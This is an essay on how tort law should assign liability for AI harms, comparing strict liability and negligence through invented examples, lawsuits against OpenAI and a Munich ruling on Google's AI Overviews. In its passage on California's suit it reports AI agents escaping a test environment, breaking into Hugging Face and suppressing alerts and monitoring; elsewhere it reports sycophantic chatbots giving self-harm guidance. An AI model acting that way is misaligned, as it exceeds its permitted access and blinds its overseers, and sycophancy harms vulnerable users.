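The choice of rule could also affect how a developer designs a model it does release. Ramakrishnan gives the example of how freely a model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model gives a million accurate answers a year. The developer earns one cent from each, or $10,000 in total, and each is worth a dollar more to the user than the user pays. Once a year, someone misuses an answer and suffers $500,000 of harm. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for that injury and would lose $490,000 a year by answering, so it would make the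 model refuse. Users would lose $1 million in value to prevent $500,000 of harm. Under negligence the developer would pay only if it was unreasonable to answer, so it could keep answering.

In practice the developer might have more to lose by refusing, since users may abandon an unhelpful chatbot. Strict liability also does not make developers pay for every harm. Weil acknowledges that nobody would be entitled to sue if AI systems spread misinformation or interfered in an election. Such harms are a reason to make developers pay more, if the benefits they don't capture are a reason to make them pay less.

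Shavell would address the problem of uncaptured benefits by combining strict liability with a subsidy. In his example, a blasting firm causes $5,000 of harm on each job and brings $1,000 of benefits to people who do not pay for them, so its price should rise by $4,000. Strict liability alone would raise the price by $5,000, and negligence would not raise it at all. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy per job would raise it by the correct amount. Weil likewise suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits people who do not pay for it.

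In the chatbot example, a subsidy equal to the uncaptured benefits leads to the right decision in both cases:

| Uncaptured benefits | Society's yearly gain from keeping the chatbot | Negligence, if courts do not question the release | Strict liability | Strict liability with a matching subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1 million | Stays on sale | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| $5 million | +$4 million | Stays on sale | Withdrawn | Stays on sale |

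Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a subsidy for AI, because the benefits are so varied and hard to predict. More importantly, a general subsidy would not change how a developer designs its model. If the government gave the developer $10 million a year for its work on AI, the developer would still lose $490,000 by letting the model answer questions about doses. To offset that loss, the government would have to pay at least 49 cents per answer, and it would also have to set a suitable rate for every other useful but risky thing the model could do. Ramakrishnan thinks legislators are unlikely to create such a scheme, and that courts should not impose strict liability as though one existed.

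The government could instead help developers pay the damages after each successful claim. Ramakrishnan regards this as effectively a government compensation fund, and sees no reason to make injured people win a lawsuit before they can receive money from it.

This is a strong objection to relying on subsidies to correct a model's individual answers. It is weaker when the decision is whether to release a model at all, because a general subsidy could keep the health chatbot on sale. The government would still have to estimate the $5 million of benefits, but so would a jury deciding whether the release was negligent. An agency could study the benefits for longer than a jury could, although companies would have an incentive to exaggerate them when applying for the subsidy.

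Weil thinks fears that strict liability will discourage innovation are overstated, since companies will still have strong reasons to invest in AI if it is as valuable as its supporters expect. This is plausible for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't apply to a service that earns its developer little despite being very valuable to the public, such as answering questions about doses.

### Paying for part of the harm

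One compromise is to make developers pay for only some of the harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) summarises Joshua Gans's economic model of AI services that both attackers and defenders can use. In this model, liability raises the price of these services, which shuts out some productive users. Gans finds that when a single company controls the market and access for cybersecurity is fixed, partial liability can be worthwhile, but full liability never is if the service is worth providing.

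In the health chatbot example, no fixed share of liability would make the company both buy the filter and keep the chatbot on sale. The filter costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of harm, so the company would buy it only if it had to pay for at least two-thirds of all harm. But if its share were more than half, the company would lose money after buying the filter and paying its share of the remaining four injuries. A legislature could solve this by making the company pay in full for injuries that the filter would have prevented, and up to half of the cost of the others. This would, in effect, combine negligence with partial strict liability.

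Lawmakers could also apply different rules to different uses of AI, as *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) recommends. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes covering some AI injuries through a federal compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation. For AI systems that give financial or legal advice, it would mostly rely on existing law, including the special duties advisers owe their clients. The analysis of incentives supports some variation of this kind, because an AI agent that attacks strangers' computers gives them no chance to protect themselves, while someone using a model to compare pension plans can check its answer before acting on it.

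### Fairness apart from incentives

Some arguments about liability do not depend on how companies respond to it. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people have a right to compensation when someone exposes them to a greater and different kind of risk than they impose in return. This principle favours strict liability for blasting and negligence for collisions between drivers, as does Lawrence Vold's distinction between shared and one-sided risks.

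Shavell objects that Fletcher's principle can rule out strict liability even when everyone would be better off with it. For example, farmers who burn undergrowth might sometimes set fire to their neighbours' land. Suppose each farmer loses $500 a year to other people's fires, and could keep their own from spreading by spending $100 a year on a precaution that no court would hear about. They would not take the precaution under negligence, but they all would under strict liability, and each would save $400 a year. Fletcher would still keep the negligence rule because the farmers expose one another to the same risk.

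This is a good reason not to treat Fletcher's principle as the only test, but it does not weaken the claim of someone who faces a one-sided risk. An AI developer can endanger millions of people who pose no comparable danger to it. Fletcher's principle would therefore support strict liability for injuries to bystanders. It applies less clearly to users, because they choose to use the system and benefit from it.

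A familiar objection to strict liability is that it is unfair to take money from someone who has done nothing wrong, as Judge Werner insisted in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co.* This objection is stronger for an individual driver than for a company that releases a product knowing it will injure some people. Such a company can treat damages as a cost of doing business, and a court can order it to pay without accusing it of wrongdoing.

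Ramakrishnan believes justice between the injured person and the defendant is central to tort law, but finds both the law and ordinary moral thinking divided over when such justice requires fault. A liability rule can also be unfair to people outside the lawsuit if it deprives them of something useful, such as software that protects against cyberattacks. For the most extreme risks, such as an engineered pandemic, Ramakrishnan thinks it plausible that preventing harm matters far more than fairness between the two parties.

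If the health chatbot gives people outside the lawsuit $5 million of benefits that the company doesn't capture, that may justify keeping it on sale. But it doesn't justify making four injured people bear $2 million of losses so that everyone else can benefit. The government could compensate them from taxes while the chatbot stayed on sale, but the company would then have no more reason than under negligence to consider the residual harm when deciding whether to sell it.

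## How hard is it to prove that an AI developer was negligent?

The case for making AI developers strictly liable depends heavily on the claim that injured people cannot realistically prove negligence. In *Strict liability*, Desai argues that strict liability would shift risk from the public to the companies hoping to make fortunes from AI. *Let's think about lowering the burden of proof for liability*, a forum post, warns that AI's complexity and opacity may protect developers from liability.

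Plaintiffs have found many faults in developers' conduct, but none of the best-known lawsuits has yet led to a verdict on whether a developer was negligent. Courts have no settled standard of care for AI developers, and the developers hold most of the evidence. It may also be impossible to trace a model's behaviour to a particular choice, or to separate the developer's part in an injury from that of other companies and the user.

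### What the lawsuits have shown

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, a mother blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. In a motion attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), her lawyers call it the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her claims over the chatbot's design and warnings to go ahead. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not show that anyone had been careless. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the case settled before the court reached the merits.

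Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he died at sixteen. According to Husch Blackwell's *Emerging Legal Challenges*, their complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his despair, gave him increasingly specific guidance on self-harm and helped him write a suicide note. They plead both strict products liability and negligence, so they could lose on one and still win on the other.

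Seven more suits followed in November. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. A complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the groups behind the suits, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hurried the launch while "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols".

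OpenAI defends its testing and also denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. The company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he'd had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Those messages could also help his parents' case, because they suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

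In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the Raine case with eleven others. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order barred motions over evidence and further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient until a trial judge took charge. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four similar suits followed in October, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that families were still pursuing their claims in December. A federal judge let a related case continue in April, but that decision concerned its overlap with a state case, not fault, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

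California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped in July from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, which means unreasonably endangering or disturbing the community. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

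*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence.

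| Lawsuit | Main criticism of the developer | Position in early December 2026 | Evidence of fault so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Unsafe design and inadequate warnings | Settled | None tested at trial |
| *Raine* and the related suits | Rushed release and too little safety testing | Pending | Allegations about internal warnings and skipped safety steps |
| California's suit | Dangerous models developed without necessary safeguards | Newly filed | OpenAI's own reports about its agents |

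California has the strongest public evidence, because much of it comes from OpenAI. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This does not yet prove negligence, since a reasonable developer might also have failed to prevent the break-in. Bonta is also not seeking compensation for an injured person, so a victory for the state would not show that such a person could win.

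### What would a careful developer have done?

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because the standard of care is hard to define. A patient who sues a surgeon can call other surgeons to explain what they would have done. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and their methods change quickly, so courts have less established practice to consult.

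Statutes and industry standards can fill part of this gap. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, as Lawfare explains. Four of the first eight ChatGPT suits rely on this kind of argument, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). But legislators are unlikely to specify details such as how many questions about methotrexate a developer should test.

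A company's own rules can also help the plaintiff. If OpenAI skipped safety steps that it had planned for GPT-4o, the families can point to those steps instead of proposing a precaution of their own and persuading a jury that it was reasonable. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that California now requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A developer that ignored its own framework would be much easier to criticise in court.

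OpenAI's point that every major lab faces the same challenge might not protect it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held that tugs should have carried working radios to receive storm warnings, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. But those radios were already on sale. If nobody yet knows how to prevent a particular failure, the plaintiff has to argue that the developer should not have released the model at all, which is much harder.

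Some scholars think courts will be able to handle AI cases under existing law. In *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), Zachary Henderson argues that negligence and products liability are flexible and have long been applied to new technologies. Henderson opposes a single strict rule for AI because an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. Legislators could write special rules for activities that might cause a catastrophe, and insurance could cover most of the harm for which nobody is legally responsible.

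History only partly supports Henderson. Judges could apply negligence to every new machine, but victims' chances of winning depended on how much they had to prove. English farmers did fairly well as long as a fire counted as evidence against the railway, but most injured factory workers did not.

### Evidence in the developer's files

An injured person usually cannot know which tests a developer ran or what its employees warned about. American plaintiffs can demand records of this in a pretrial process called discovery, but they must first file a complaint detailed enough to survive a challenge. When the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, for example, the state claimed personal knowledge only of the company's public statements and pleaded everything else "upon information and belief". Bonta investigated the Hugging Face break-in before suing, but he still complains that OpenAI's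 lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations.

Whistleblowers have revealed some of what happened inside OpenAI, and judges can order AI developers to hand over more records. A woman sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT user who was allegedly stalking her, and the judge ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs within eight days of the date she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A full history of how a company trained and tested its model is harder to obtain than chat logs.

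Cost may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The lawyers who asked to join the ChatGPT cases expected terabytes of data and many corporate and expert witnesses. Suppose, with invented figures, that proving a developer's negligence costs $600,000 and the methotrexate patient's claim is worth $80,000. Her lawyer would turn the case down even if she were certain to win. If twelve patients with similar claims split the cost, each would pay $50,000 and the lawsuit would be worth bringing.

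### Behaviour that nobody can explain

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares traditional software to a vending machine, whose designer decides in advance what each button does. An AI spam filter instead develops its own rules from examples of spam and ordinary email. Large AI models also learn from examples, and they consist of billions or trillions of numbers that are very hard to interpret, so even the developer may be unable to say why its model gave a patient the wrong dose.

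Abraham and Sharkey respond that courts usually do not need to know how the model reached its answer, because they can ask whether the company behaved reasonably or whether its design was reasonable. A developer that sold a model for medical use without testing it on any questions about doses would be careless whatever was happening inside the model. The families' allegations about GPT-4o are similar, because they concern a decision by managers to hurry a launch.

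Abraham and Sharkey are convincing about carelessness, but a plaintiff must also show that more care would have prevented the injury. This can be easier with AI than it was with Gladys Escola's shattered bottle. If the developer has kept the same version of the model, an expert can ask it the patient's question thousands of times, with and without a proposed filter, and count the wrong answers. Testing whether a different training method would have helped would be much harder, because the expert might have to train another model.

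Even good statistics may not let an injured person prove that negligence caused the injury. Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong dose in 20 of every million answers, each wrong dose injures one patient, and reasonable testing would have cut the number to 12. Testing would have spared eight of the twenty patients, but nobody can tell which eight, so each can show only a 40 per cent chance that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Civil courts normally require more than 50 per cent, so all twenty would lose. If testing would have cut the number to eight, each patient would have a 60 per cent chance and all twenty could win, including the eight whom testing would not have saved.

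Herbosch thinks the problem of causation in AI cases closely resembles one in medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have helped the patient. Some American courts compensate malpractice victims for the chance they lost. If courts did the same for the first group of twenty patients, and each patient lost $100,000, the developer would pay each of them $40,000. It would pay $800,000 in total, which equals the harm its carelessness caused. Under strict liability, it would pay $2 million.

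### Several companies and a user

In most of the ChatGPT lawsuits, OpenAI filled every role from developer to deployer, so there is no dispute between companies. The methotrexate patient, by contrast, would face a developer, a software firm and a pharmacy chain, each of which could blame the others.

Agents can make responsibility even harder to divide. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship he had not asked for, costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The agent's developer could not have predicted that particular deal, and negligent defendants generally pay only for foreseeable harm. Some scholars reply that developers can foresee failures of this general kind. Yao accepts this as a reason for developers to owe a duty of care, but doesn't think it shows how to divide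 the blame.

Yao proposes that courts rely on the interaction log, a record of the user's instructions and the steps the system took. In the methotrexate case, a detailed log could show whether the model generated the daily schedule itself or copied it from the software firm's database. The patient could then learn which company to sue, but not whether that company had been careless. Yao also notes that a California law, AB 316, stops companies from escaping liability merely by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

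The user's own actions can be a more serious problem for plaintiffs. OpenAI points to Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff would still have to prove causation. If a jury believes that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, his parents will lose their strict liability claims as well as their negligence claims. Strict liability would help them much more if the jury accepted causation but thought OpenAI had tested the model properly.

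### Treating the failure as evidence

Courts could make negligence easier to prove without adopting strict liability. They already do this through *res ipsa loquitur*, which let the jury in *Escola* infer negligence from the explosion. The jury does not have to draw that inference. The defendant can respond with evidence of its precautions, and it wins if the jury finds the two sides equally convincing.

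This rule does not fit AI very well. Models make mistakes even when careful companies train them, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of carelessness than an exploding bottle. The rule also requires exclusive control, which is hard to show when three companies contributed to the system. Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The California Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses who had treated him to explain what had happened, because he had been unconscious and could not know who was responsible.

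A stronger measure is to shift the burden of proof. Once the patient had shown that the assistant's answer injured her, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care, and it would lose if the evidence was missing or evenly balanced. German law puts this burden on drivers, and California puts a similar one on manufacturers under one of its tests for design defects. The EU's new product liability rules also contain presumptions, but about defects. Shifting the burden would give developers a reason to keep records, and the company that has the files would pay to explain them. But a developer that proved it had taken reasonable care would still owe the patient nothing.

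Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for AI in negligence law, modelled on the one in products liability. A case could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the system's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, such as hacking or fraud, or clearly fell short of what people can legitimately expect from a safe system.

The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of the first kind. If Hugging Face sued, it could reach a jury without knowing how OpenAI had built its testing environment, because breaking into a company's servers would be a crime if a person did it. Products liability would help little, since OpenAI was testing the agents and had not sold them. Hugging Face might still lose if the harm was purely financial, because negligence law seldom covers such harm. Ramakrishnan would therefore also extend the duty of care to financial and emotional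 harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

Ramakrishnan's doctrine would leave the final decision to the jury, and a developer with excellent evidence of care should still win. But Justice Traynor suspected that juries in the bottle cases ignored such evidence and made the bottlers pay. If juries did the same to AI developers, the doctrine would amount to strict liability for obvious failures. Developers would then bear the costs of strict liability without being certain that it applied to them.

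### An absurd dose and a plausible one

Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant tells the patient to take fifty methotrexate tablets at once, and she does so because a fever has confused her. Suppose too that one developer in five skips reasonable tests on dosage. The careless developer's model gives an absurd dose in 20 of every million answers, and each careful developer's model does so in one. If the five models each give a million answers, 20 of the 24 absurd doses, or 83 per cent, will come from the careless developer's model. A jury could reasonably infer carelessness from the dose alone. The patient would also have a strong case under the malfunction doctrine, because nobody expects a medication assistant to recommend fifty tablets.

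Suppose the assistant gives the weekly dose as a daily one, as in the original example. This mistake is harder to eliminate, so the careless developer's model makes it 20 times in a million answers and each careful developer's model makes it 12 times. Of the 68 such answers the five models produce, only 29 per cent come from the careless developer's model, so the mistake by itself is no longer good evidence of negligence. Even if the patient could prove that her developer was the careless one, there would be only a 40 per cent chance that testing would have saved her.

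The malfunction doctrine might still help her, depending on what a court thought she could legitimately expect. Methotrexate's weekly schedule is standard medical information, and the pharmacy chain offered the assistant for this kind of question. She would have a weaker argument against the developer of the general-purpose model, especially if the right dose had depended on her kidney function or her other medicines. Shifting the burden of proof would force developers to produce their test results, but four of the five could show they had been careful, and their victims would recover nothing.

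The medical cases against OpenAI look more like the plausible dose. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A pastor says ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

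Most people would question an instruction to swallow fifty tablets, so the errors that injure them will usually be ones that look reasonable. A malfunction doctrine helps least with those errors. If a carefully tested model makes a plausible mistake, the injured patient will lose a negligence claim even if the court has every document and the developer must prove that it took care.

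## Where does the comparison with machines break down for general-purpose models?

Strict liability would help the patient who received the plausible dose, and it would suit some AI systems about as well as it suited exploding bottles. A self-driving car has one job. When it hits someone, the failure is obvious, the injury is physical, and anyone can compare its crash rate per million miles with that of human drivers. The software in an insulin pump is similar. Ramakrishnan calls the models in such systems narrow, because one that drives a car cannot also diagnose diseases, and notes that most legal scholarship on AI liability has been about them. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, for example, wanted a new liability regime for highly automated vehicles, partly because they expected negligence cases to become costly arguments over obscure engineering failures.

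A general-purpose model can explain a tax form, keep a widower company and write a computer virus. Criminals can use it, other companies can retrain it, and much of the harm it does comes through words. Supporters of strict liability have replies to the problems these features create, but some of those replies require giving up much of the rule.

### A coding teacher with a few bad students

Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and empties it. If developers had to pay for every harm their models made possible, the model's developer would owe the stranger the money. The developer of a very efficient e-mail tool would also be liable if someone used it to send malicious software to more computers. Ramakrishnan, who gives both examples, thinks virtually all courts would reject such a rule.

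The railway cases are little help here, because the company was running the engine when it threw the sparks. Shops whose customers misuse what they buy are a closer comparison, and American courts have protected those shops even from many negligence claims. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to find out whether a customer has a driving licence. Selling cars is a normal and useful business, although some buyers will certainly drive badly.

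A developer is even less able than a car dealer to identify customers who will misuse the product. Few people say they are learning to program in order to steal, so the developer could avoid teaching thieves only by making the model a worse teacher for everyone. Ramakrishnan adds that the developer of a narrow model can foresee most of the ways people might abuse it, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to do the same. This also makes the risk hard to insure, because an insurer needs some idea of what could go wrong to set a price.

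Supporters of strict liability can answer by narrowing the rule. In the version that Ramakrishnan links to Weil and the law professor Renee Henson, developers are liable without proof of fault only for harm that results from a model's abnormally dangerous abilities. Designing a new pathogen would count as such an ability, but teaching programming or sending e-mail would not.

This answers the case of the thief well, but it leaves most misuse to negligence law. The AI researcher Andrew Ng would go further and exempt general-purpose models entirely, leaving liability only for products built on them for particular customers. Ramakrishnan calls complete immunity indefensible. If a user described a planned theft in detail and the developer ignored alerts from its own monitoring system, it is hard to see why the model's usefulness to other people should excuse the developer.

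### What counts as a malfunction?

A burst boiler has clearly failed, but the same chatbot reply can be a terrible failure in one conversation and good service in another. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability and discusses with it how a model might respond to a depressed person. The chatbot gives him information that he later uses to end his own life. If he had shown clear signs of distress, most people would say the chatbot had malfunctioned. Because he did not, Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable.

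Courts could look instead at what the developer meant the model to do. Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor and the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argued in July 2026 that this would punish developers for trying to make their systems safer. Under the Restatement (Third), a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and Geistfeld finds that the Restatement's drafters extended the same idea to malfunctions. That works for an airbag, which the manufacturer designs to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. An airbag that inflates as designed has not malfunctioned in this sense, even if the passenger is still hurt.

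Programmers usually write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so the intended design is the safe outcome. Every harmful answer that gets past the filter departs from that design, so the developer is strictly liable however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

The health chatbot with the $2 million filter shows how the tax could work. If the company installs the filter, the four injuries that still happen each year count as malfunctions, and the company pays $2 million in damages on top of the $2 million for the filter. If it leaves the filter out and never undertakes to block anything, none of the ten injuries departs from its intentions. The victims would then have to prove that the design was defective. If they could not afford to, the company would pay nothing, so protecting six people would cost it $4 million a year.

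But the company would still buy the filter if it had to pay for every injury, whatever its intentions. The perfection tax arises when the law is strict about failed safety measures but lenient about missing ones. It is therefore a strong objection to a strict rule that depends on the developer's intentions, but it doesn't apply to a rule that depends only on harm.

Courts may also avoid the tax under existing law. Ramakrishnan thinks a chatbot's malfunctions probably do not count as manufacturing defects, because they affect the whole product line. A court could also find that the company designed its filter to catch most, but not all, dangerous answers, so that missing a few would not be a departure from the design.

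Geistfeld proposes returning to section 402A of 1965, which he reads as a rule about products that perform more dangerously than consumers expect. People who have been adequately warned that a filter misses some harmful answers do not expect it to catch them all. A missed answer would no longer automatically be a malfunction, and the company could install the filter without adding to its liability.

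This removes the tax, but consumer expectations are a poor guide to a product with thousands of uses. Advice to take fifty tablets would fall short of them, but it is much less clear what people expect when they ask a general-purpose chatbot about a rash. The remedy also depends heavily on what makes a warning adequate, since a developer could warn that any answer might be wrong and then argue that nobody was entitled to expect better.

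Bystanders may do even worse. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a victim injured by a bomb made from fertiliser sued the manufacturer. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan cites the case as a warning, because the farmer's expectations should not have decided what the manufacturer owed the victim. A person attacked with the help of an AI model could lose for the same reason if the model had performed as its user expected.

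Supporters of strict liability could reply that they do not need the idea of a malfunction, since a tiger's owner is liable for its bite even though nothing is wrong with the tiger. But if courts applied that rule to all of a chatbot's output, the developer would be liable for the lawyer's death too. Supporters must either define malfunction or limit the rule to a few dangers that are as easy to recognise as a tiger.

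### When someone else alters the model

General-purpose models often change after they leave the developer, whereas the boiler that landed on Harvey Losee's property was still as its maker had sold it. For example, a university might retrain a model to diagnose rare diseases and do it badly. California's highest court dealt with a comparable problem in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). It refused to hold manufacturers of non-defective equipment liable for harm from dangerous parts that other companies had supplied, and doubted that they could insure against such "unknowable risks and hazards".

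Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and post the result for others to use. The developer cannot recall the copies and usually cannot see what people do with them.

Products liability covers open models unevenly because it applies only to commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that gives away a model to increase demand for its other products might be covered, but one that publishes a model purely for research almost certainly is not. If courts extended the law to free releases, a hobbyist who built a free app on the model could also be liable, since everyone in the chain of distribution is liable for a defective product.

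It can also be hard to prove which model a criminal used. Suppose hackers used an open model to shut down a hospital's computers, and five equally suitable open models were available. The hospital can show only a 20 per cent chance that any particular developer's model was involved, which is too low for an ordinary civil claim. If the hackers had used a model on a developer's own servers, the developer might have been able to identify it from its logs. Developers therefore have a reason to release models openly, even though this is riskier. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence partly corrects this, because publishing a dangerous model without good reason can be careless. Under strict liability, the developer's reasons would be irrelevant, and it would still avoid liability if nobody could trace the attack to its model.

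Supporters of strict liability can reply that nobody forces a developer to publish. Justice Blackburn said that people must keep dangerous things in at their peril, and a company that posts its weights online has chosen to release them. *United States v. Stevens* (2008) is a partial precedent. Florida's supreme court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against a thief using it to kill people, although the duty was only to take reasonable care.

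*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a different reply. It argues that courts sometimes cannot separate a person's contribution to a joint result from an AI system's, and that they should then stop trying to trace the cause and rely on strict liability or no-fault schemes that cover whole enterprises or sectors. This makes sense when a user and an agent have shaped a plan together over hundreds of exchanges, but it has little bearing on the university, whose records would show exactly who retrained the model and with what data. Mukherjee and Chang reserve their principle for cases in which the origin remains unclear after reasonable record-keeping.

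A better limit would depend on where the danger came from. If the university's bad data taught the model to misdiagnose patients, the university created the danger, and the developer should not be strictly liable. If a stranger removes the safeguards from a model that could already design a pathogen, the developer should still be strictly liable, because it created the dangerous ability that the stranger exposed.

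This limit would still heavily burden open models, which reduce the power of a few large companies and let outside researchers study how the models work. Ramakrishnan is unsure whether a developer should be liable even in negligence when someone removes a model's safeguards against defamation and reposts it, because such claims might make open development too expensive.

### Harm done by words

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam". An "AI Overview", a summary written by a generative model, appeared above the usual links and began "Yes". According to the summary, the publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and kept changing its name to avoid being identified. The system had confused the publisher with unrelated companies.

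The publisher complained on 2 February, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and a related company or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The decision became widely known in June.

German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, which become liable only after someone notifies them of a clear violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains why the Munich judges did not extend this protection to Google's AI Overview. The overview was a new text containing claims that appeared on none of the pages it cited. The judges also thought such summaries were not essential, because ordinary links already make the internet usable, and they rejected Google's argument that users should check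 the answers. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports a further reason, that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy.

Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that the company intended to appeal. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under other laws, and Vetrugno expects Germany's highest civil court to consider the issue in the Hamm case.

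The Munich decision resembles strict liability in that it rested on whose words these were, not on how carefully Google had trained its model. But it was an order to stop, which German courts can make without finding fault, while damages usually require intention or negligence. Google also both developed the system and showed its answers to the public. The court's reasoning would apply most naturally to a deployer, such as a restaurant guide that publishes AI summaries under its own name, and might not reach the company that trained the model.

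American law leaves less room for strict liability when words cause the harm. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may not hold publishers or broadcasters liable for defaming a private individual unless they were at fault. Free speech concerns can also limit liability for physical harm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable, in negligence or products liability, for dangerous errors in an encyclopedia of mushrooms, partly because of what it called "the gentle tug of the First Amendment". The methotrexate patient might face the same defence, although an answer about her own tablets is much closer to a pharmacist's advice than to a reference book.

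American courts also restrict claims for lost money and distress. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Cardozo held that accountants who carelessly prepared an audit report owed nothing to an outsider who lost money relying on it. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and talks about share prices. Anyone who loses money following the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader. Existing law treats the developer of an AI sales agent that commits fraud much the same way.

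These limits exist for good reasons. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said they were grieving as if for a friend. If developers had to pay for all severe distress, they might owe damages for retiring an old model. One false answer about a company could also cost thousands of investors money, and their total losses would bear little relation to anything the developer had done.

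*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) gives the best argument for making companies responsible anyway. If a company hired people to write its summaries, it would be liable for their mistakes, and it should not escape that liability by replacing them with software. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, the airline argued that it wasn't responsible because the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal ruled for the customer.

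Schneier also calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 false summaries a second, based on more than five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10 per cent. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces an AI summary. Most of the errors would be harmless, but even a tiny fraction of them could hurt many people. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

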